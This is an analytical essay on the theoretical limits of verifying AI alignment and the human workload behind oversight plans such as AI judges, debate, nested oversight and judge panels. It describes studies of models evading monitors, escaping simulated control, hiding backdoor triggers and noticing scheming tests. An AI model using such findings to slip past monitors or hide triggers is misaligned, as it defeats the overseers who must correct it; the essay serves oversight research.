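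The proof only rules out a controller that makes the right decision about every program. A controller that blocks everything it can't prove harmless would still keep people safe, though it would also block some harmless programs. Being able to run any program also doesn't make a machine able to do harm. In the formal model, a program that contains no harmful instruction is safe, however complicated its calculations are. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, argues that the result doesn't rule out practical work on safety.

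Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard containment would be in practice by comparing it to finding "busy beavers", very small programs that do as much as possible before stopping. In 2016 the best known program with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to determine whether about 40 others of that size ever stop. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers settled the remaining cases with a machine-checked proof. It showed that the old record was the maximum for five states, but the general problem is still undecidable.

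*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Turing and Gödel to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. Such a system can still be predictable in some respects. For example, we can predict that a chess program's next move will be legal, even though few people can predict which move it will make.

### Sound, complete and fast

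Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no alignment checker can be sound, complete and tractable, but that any two of these properties are possible together. A checker is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system, *complete* if it never rejects an aligned one, and *tractable* if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

Part of the argument concerns computing time. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no fast method works for all of them if P ≠ NP. Agarwal uses Rice's theorem for systems that can carry out any computation, but adds that today's language models aren't strictly such systems because their context windows and numerical precision are limited.

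The rest of the argument concerns testing. Suppose a system answers 1 to every number above a hidden cut-off, and we count it as aligned if the cut-off is at most 0.05. Systems with cut-offs of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only to numbers between those two values. If no test uses a number in that range, the checker can't tell the aligned system from the misaligned one.

This argument is valid for a checker that sees only answers. But Agarwal's definition gives the checker the system itself, so the checker can settle the question by reading the cut-off from the code. Even without the code, a single test at 0.05 distinguishes the two systems. In the general lower bound, Agarwal avoids this problem by choosing the standard for alignment after the checker has chosen its tests, but a real checker would know the standard in advance.

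Agarwal also trained a small network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units and checked it with a fast, sound method. The method certified regions covering up to 49% of the inputs on which the network was supposed to be safe, but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. An exact check would be easy here. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear in each piece, so a computer could check them all.

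### An error rate of one in a billion

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verifying a system's safety remains intractable even if a small error rate is allowed. The proof starts with a logical formula containing m yes-or-no variables and builds a policy that acts unsafely on any combination of values that makes the formula false. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations. Deciding whether it is true for all of them is coNP-complete, so no fast general method exists if P ≠ NP. Since the formula might be false for just one of the 2^m combinations, the proof works for any permitted error rate below 2^−m.

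Yao expects society to demand error rates of one in a billion from powerful AI systems, and places this figure well inside the intractable region. However, the region shrinks as the number of variables, m, grows. With 29 variables, 2^−29 is about two in a billion, so the theorem applies, but a computer can try all 537 million possible inputs. With 30 or more variables, one in a billion is above 2^−m, so the theorem no longer applies. By the rule of three, about three billion random tests without a failure are enough, regardless of the number of variables.

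Yao also claims that safe policies have zero volume among all the possible settings of a network's weights, so training would almost never find one. But the proof assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its weights. So if a network has more than the required margin, all networks with nearly the same weights are safe too, and together they have a positive volume. Yao's own experiment also counts against the claim, because 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold. If safe policies had zero volume, a random sample should have contained none.

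Safe policies may still be rare among random ones, but developers don't choose policies at random. People regularly write correct sentences, even though almost no random string of letters forms one.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, under strict definitions of those terms. An *accurate* system never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know". A *trusted* system is one that people assume is accurate. A *human-level* system can solve every problem that a person can provably solve.

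The simplest version of Panigrahy and Sharan's proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs always stop. They describe a program G that takes a program P as input and runs A on P. If A judges that P always stops, G runs P on P's own code and outputs something different from the result. Otherwise, G stops at once.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only when P is certain to stop. But if A confirmed that G always stops, G would have to produce an output different from its own when given its own code, which is a contradiction. So A has to answer "don't know". A person who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that G always stops, which A can't do.

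The person can do this only by assuming that A is accurate. If it isn't, G may run forever. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from certifying A. A's developers could have a complete proof of its accuracy, and A would still answer "don't know" about G. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that such a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems.

The limit remains even when the system can answer with probabilities. Panigrahy and Sharan also study a system that estimates the chance that a program will stop and must be right to within 25 percentage points whenever it gives an answer. There is still a program, again built around the system judging it, that provably stops at least 99% of the time but on which the system must always abstain.

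### Programs that come with a proof

A gatekeeper can admit only the programs it can prove safe, so nobody has to run arbitrary ones. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, which adds small programs to the core of an operating system only if they pass an automatic safety check. Another example is *proof-carrying code*, in which each program comes with a proof that a computer can check.

A gatekeeper of this kind always rejects some safe programs. For any sound set of rules, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rules can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and opens the safe if it finds one. A certificate would therefore make the program unsafe, so sound rules can't produce one, and the program never opens the safe. It is only slightly longer than the rules.

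*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes building each AI system from operations already proven to be aligned, instead of checking an arbitrary model afterwards. The paper would also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps.

A time limit makes questions about safety answerable, because a checker can run the program until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than running the program, because a program can run the checker on its own code and do the opposite of what the checker predicts. In tests with eight limits between 8 and 1,024 steps, a checker that ran programs for only half the limit was wrong every time about the program written to defeat it. Limited memory also makes the questions answerable in principle, but 300 bits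 of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Most programs are not written to defeat a checker, and the typical program can be much easier to check than the worst case. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones. A 64-step test missed only two unsafe programs across all lengths, and a 128-step test missed none. These figures leave out programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle couldn't determine, and random programs are very different from trained AI systems.

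Researchers have also proved properties of real software. They spent about 20 person-years on a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. Rice's theorem didn't rule this out, because the proof had to cover only one program. AI systems can now write machine-checkable proofs too, which could greatly reduce the labor such work requires.

A machine-checked proof can also reduce the need for human oversight. People only have to check that the theorem states the property they want, without reading the proof. This is realistic for memory errors, which have an exact definition. Nobody has one for "aligned", and a proof about seL4 doesn't show that anyone can prove similar things about a large trained network.

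### When a developer can't restrict the system

The pessimists' best reply is that developers may be unable to use these workarounds. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need a general programming language and information about the whole world. A company may also feel unable to restrict its systems if its competitors don't restrict theirs. This is a serious practical problem, but unlike Rice's theorem it can change, because it depends on what people want to build and how good their proof methods are.

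A system may also rewrite itself after someone has certified it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues against Melo and colleagues that a proof about one finite system doesn't cover what that system becomes next. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the changes themselves and proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property will survive the next change. Developers could accept only changes that come with a new proof, but according to Gumbau Mezquita, every such method sacrifices some generality, speed or exactness. The loss may be acceptable if the system can still make most useful changes.

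Yao argues that worst cases matter more for capable AI systems because a system with the wrong goals would look for them. The Road Runner agent, for example, found the one corner where its Blocker failed. Someone could also hide a dangerous trigger in a system. Yao describes a trap controlled by a *pseudorandom function*, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. Yao's version goes off on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would reveal it 99.9% of the time. But if the trap went off only when 40 output bits were all 1, random tests would trigger it about once in a trillion tries, while someone with the key might trigger it deliberately. This is a strong objection to relying on random tests, but it doesn't apply to a proof that covers every input.

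Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites the results of Agarwal, Yao and Alfonseca and colleagues to support the claim that alignment is "not solvable". More specifically, Großmann argues that no general guarantee is available for systems used under open-ended conditions, but accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable and that the computational results concern the worst case.

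Großmann's argument about scale doesn't depend on undecidability. If a system fails once in ten million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it fails 100 times a day. Some failures may also spread when systems copy themselves. This is a good reason to demand very low failure rates, but none of these theorems puts a lower limit on the failure rate developers can achieve. A system that nobody can certify might fail only once in a trillion uses, or never fail at all.

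Großmann also discusses *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal to prove that a system meets a safety specification within a mathematical model of the world. Such a proof applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate, and Großmann doubts that anyone can make one accurate enough for an open and changing environment. This difficulty is probably a greater obstacle than undecidability, because even a flawless proof doesn't protect against dangers the model leaves out.

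### Which results depend on unproved assumptions

No new algorithm can overturn the results about what is computable at all, but most of the results about speed depend on unproved assumptions.

| Result | What it rules out | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem; Alfonseca and colleagues | A checker that is right about every program | No unproved assumption |
| Panigrahy and Sharan | A system that is accurate, trusted and human-level | No unproved assumption |
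| Pérez-Acle, with a time limit | A checker that is always right and much faster than running the program | No unproved assumption |
| Agarwal, on testing | A sound and complete verdict from a limited number of tests | The checker sees only answers |
| Agarwal, on ReLU networks; Yao, on formulas | A fast, exact check that works in every case | P ≠ NP |
| Yao, on hidden traps | A fast check that finds every trap | Secure pseudorandom functions, which can't exist if P = NP |

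Großmann cites a proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of one type of transformer, the kind of network behind language models, is EXPSPACE-complete. This rules out a fast general method for verifying those properties, even if P = NP.

None of the results in the table depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. But the refutation does weaken a claim that people often add to such results. Yao, for example, says that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially. P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time methods. A method that takes n^(log₂ n) steps isn't polynomial either, but with 1,024 variables it needs 2^100 steps, while trying every combination takes 2^1024. The Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out methods this fast for 3-SAT, and a stronger version, now also refuted, implied that no method for related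 problems could do much better than trying every combination. In practice, verification hasn't become easier, because OpenAI's algorithm saves no time on any input that a computer could store.

P versus NP is still open. If P = NP and someone found a practical algorithm, computers could quickly check Agarwal's networks and Yao's formulas. Bob could also factor the 2,000-digit number that Alice used to hide a false claim in a debate.

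More computing power would not reduce the amount of information people have to supply. Picking one policy in a million would still take 20 yes-or-no answers, and the lower bounds of Nayebi and of Cho and Sun hold however much computing power is available.

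## Oversight plans that leave out the cost

Developers can't have people check everything their AI systems do, so oversight plans often depend on much less human input. These plans tend to rely on four claims: systems that ask for help when unsure will soon need almost none, AI judges can stand in for people, checking work is easier than doing it, and the mistakes of many judges average out. Each claim is true under some conditions, and those conditions determine how much human work remains.

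### Systems that ask less and less

Plaut and colleagues describe their 2025 agent as "becoming self-sufficient" because the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero, as it does for Cohen and Hutter's agent. Plaut and colleagues prove this under their stated assumptions. They imagine a doctor who supervises AI surgeons and takes over in tricky situations.

The theorems don't guarantee that this happens soon. When situations vary along one dimension, the bound on the 2025 agent's query rate halves each time the number of steps grows 16-fold. In ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps. Ignoring constant factors, the bound in ten dimensions falls to 10% after 10^22 steps, or about 300 million years at a million steps per second.

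The mentor's total workload can also grow while the agent's rate of asking falls. In one dimension, an agent that does 16 times as much work asks half as often but needs eight times as many answers in total. These are only upper bounds, but Plaut and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that no agent can ask rarely and still stay safe for every rule its mentor might follow. The claim still holds for narrow tasks, or for systems that already know a lot when they start.

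### AI judges in place of people

An AI judge can compare a million answers overnight. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) lists scalability as a main benefit of AI judges, since they reduce the need for human involvement. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites Constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback based on written principles, as evidence that such principles can partly replace continuous human judgement.

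Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much human labelling an AI judge can save. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model is right. The judge marks a huge number of answers, people mark a small sample, and the developer uses the sample to correct the judge's average. If the judge's marks have correlation ρ with the true ones, the best correction multiplies the number of human labels needed by 1 − ρ². When the judge is no more accurate than the model, this factor is at least one half, so the judge can save at most half the human labels, however many answers it marks.

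Suppose the model and the judge are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and never wrong on the same question. The judge marks 20% of the model's answers wrong, and half of those marks are the judge's own mistakes. Estimating the model's accuracy to within two percentage points takes about 860 human labels without the judge and 480 with it. If the judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the model, it marks every answer right and saves no human labels.

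Without human labels to correct it, a judge can rank models backwards. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A also gets five of the other 20 right and B gets 15. The judge marks an answer right when it matches the judge's own, so it gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

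In the experiments, the judge cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when it was one of the best models and the models it assessed were much weaker. The reduction is smallest for new models that may be better than any available judge, which are the ones developers most need help evaluating.

Correcting a judge's known biases also requires human labels. AI judges often prefer long answers, so a developer might adjust for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this helps when length is unrelated to quality. But on a set of summaries that people had scored, the longer ones were better, and the adjustment lowered the judge's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. A developer could not tell from the judge's verdicts alone which case applied.

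The limit of one half applies to measuring a model and doesn't rule out larger savings in training. AI judges can reduce the human work needed to measure the newest models, but they can't replace it.

### Overseers weaker than the system

Irving and colleagues based debate on the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Many answers are easier to check than to find, but for some classes of rules, a prover's help saves almost no labels. And debate helps only if the honest debater can find the flaw.

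Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect oversight to become harder as the gap in ability between system and overseer widens, so they plan to use AI systems to help overseers. Whether this works depends on how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap grows.

Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something:

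- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them.
- In Debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer after hearing two debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a deliberate flaw in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI system from escaping its company.

Engels and colleagues gave each model a score in each role on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win ten games out of eleven. They fitted lines relating these scores to the models' general ability, measured by ratings on the public site Chatbot Arena. They then used the lines to predict how often oversight would succeed if the system's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's.

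The predictions allow for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so if each of five steps works 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time. The table gives the results with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
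| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing at random. The predicted rates fall further for stronger systems.

Some details are more encouraging. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their flaws worked, not because the flaws were harder to spot. The percentages are extrapolated from simple games in which models were prompted to deceive, so they are weak evidence about any particular system, but they suggest that an overseer's advantage can disappear quickly.

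*FormalJudge* (2026) shows one way to help a weaker overseer. In its tests, ordinary AI judges became less accurate at detecting deception as the agents they judged grew larger. In the paper's own method, the judge only extracts simple facts, and a logic solver combines them. This method's accuracy stayed above 90%, even when a model with 7 billion parameters judged an agent with 72 billion. It works when someone can write down exactly what counts as a violation.

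*ReplayRCA* (2026) tested AI supervisors that could step in while an agent worked. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 29.1 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, scored 27.5, which is too close to rank them. The other three supervisors, including GPT-6.1 Sol, were at least six points behind, though most pairwise differences were not statistically significant. The two leaders also wrote the most reasoning at each checkpoint, 5,906 and 8,660 tokens compared with 1,008 for GPT-6.1 Sol. How much a supervisor reasons may therefore matter as much as its general ability.

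### Many judges with the same blind spot

If one judge is unreliable, a developer can ask several and take the majority view. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes a 2024 proposal by Verga and colleagues, who found that panels of smaller, varied models beat single large judges on six data sets. A theorem that Condorcet published in 1785 supports the idea. It shows that if every judge is right more often than not and the judges' errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows.

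Shared errors change this. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of questions. In one case, all the errors are independent. In the other, all the judges are wrong on the same 10% of questions, and each is independently wrong on one in nine of the rest.

| Judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
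| 101 | less than one in a billion | 10.0% |

Extra judges remove the independent errors but leave the 10% untouched. Statisticians summarise the loss by the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. As k grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/φ but never exceeds it. In the table's second case φ is 0.44, so nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than 2.25.

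Kohli found much the same in practice. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, with a ceiling of about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong 0.02%. The panel beat its best member by only 0.2 percentage points and lost to the best member on two similar tests. Many of the questions were ambiguous, but even where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent judges.

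Choosing better judges may not help. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open-weight models raised that effective number, but the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

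People share errors too. Kohli estimated that ten human raters were equivalent to between four and six independent ones. Averaging therefore reduces only the errors that judges don't share. Hossain and colleagues recommend finding the shared errors with a small set of trusted examples, which someone has to supply.

### Research that people judge badly

Plans to automate alignment research combine the claims about checking and about AI workers. AI agents would study whether the next generation of models is safe, people would review the results, and the next generation would then take over more of the work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

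Some tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how well results from an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a much more capable one. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice but keep making the others.

Suppose a body of research contains 100 errors. Reviewers catch 90% of the 50 obvious ones and 10% of the 50 subtle ones, so they find half of all the errors. Of the 50 that remain, 45 are subtle, so a second review of the same kind catches only nine, or 18%. Agents that learn from such reviews would make a growing share of their errors where reviewers are weakest, so their work would look better.

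Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes no human colleague would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Agents also produce more work than people can read closely. Ten papers that support the same conclusion may all rest on one assumption, and an error in it would undermine all ten, just as a shared blind spot can mislead ten judges at once.

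Human researchers make undetected errors too, and science usually corrects them when a later experiment fails. In alignment, deploying a dangerous system might be what reveals the error. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss such errors, so the size of the problem is unknown, but they do show why a high approval rate from reviewers can't settle how large it is.

### How much attention the law requires

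Overseeing a task takes attention, even when people can judge it well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities it requires. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and people who seldom do a task themselves lose the skill to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. This loss of ability also weakens the case for agents that ask for help less and less, because Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy stays fixed, however rarely the agent asks.

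Careless approvals can harm the system too. If developers train the system to treat these approvals as success, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a long plan. Much of the evidence on lasting skill loss is still early.

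Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its outputs, and override or stop it. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but the article sets no minimum time per decision and no limit on how many decisions one person may handle. The only number it gives is for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though they may make the same mistake if both have seen the system's suggestion.

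Suppose an agent asks for approval 600 times in an eight-hour day, and a careful review takes five minutes. One person has time to review 96 requests this way, or 16% of them. That person may have all the training and authority the law requires and still approve the other 504 without a proper review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes oversight capacity from the oversight an organisation actually achieves. Mitchell and colleagues find that governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require.

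A rule could instead require evidence that overseers are paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, for example, planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the overseer catches. If an overseer catches all of about 60 planted errors, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. Reviewing planted errors also takes the overseer's time, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge their staff.

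### Ordinary cases, prior knowledge and high stakes

Planners can fairly object that many of the bounds describe the hardest problem in a class, which their systems may never meet. Shah, Irpan and colleagues say their approach doesn't have to withstand arbitrarily capable systems. They expect general abilities to grow without large sudden jumps, so developers can prepare for the next few steps and test their methods along the way. This is a good answer to the undecidability results and to lower bounds that rely on contrived problems, but a weaker one to shared errors, which Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured on ordinary questions. Such testing also works only if people notice when a method has failed.

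Pretraining already supplies a great deal of human information, which is partly why Google's researchers needed fewer than 500 expert labels. But the AI judges in Dorner and colleagues' experiments had also been pretrained, and they still rarely cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Similar training data may also be one reason different companies' models make the same mistakes, though Hossain and colleagues' experiments don't identify the cause.

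Planners can also concentrate oversight where the stakes are high. *The Oversight Game* (2025) proves that, under certain structural conditions, an agent can minimise oversight and remain safe. Mitchell and colleagues want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need it. This reply is probably the most useful of the three, since most of what an agent does is harmless.

How much reading people can safely skip depends on the filter that chooses what they see. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and a filter sends people 1,000 actions, including nine of the dangerous ones. People read 1% of the actions, and one dangerous action a day gets through among the other 99,000. To show with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than one a day, people would have to read about 297,000 of the actions it let through, three days' worth, and find none dangerous.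 They would have to repeat this whenever a change to the agent or the filter might affect the result.
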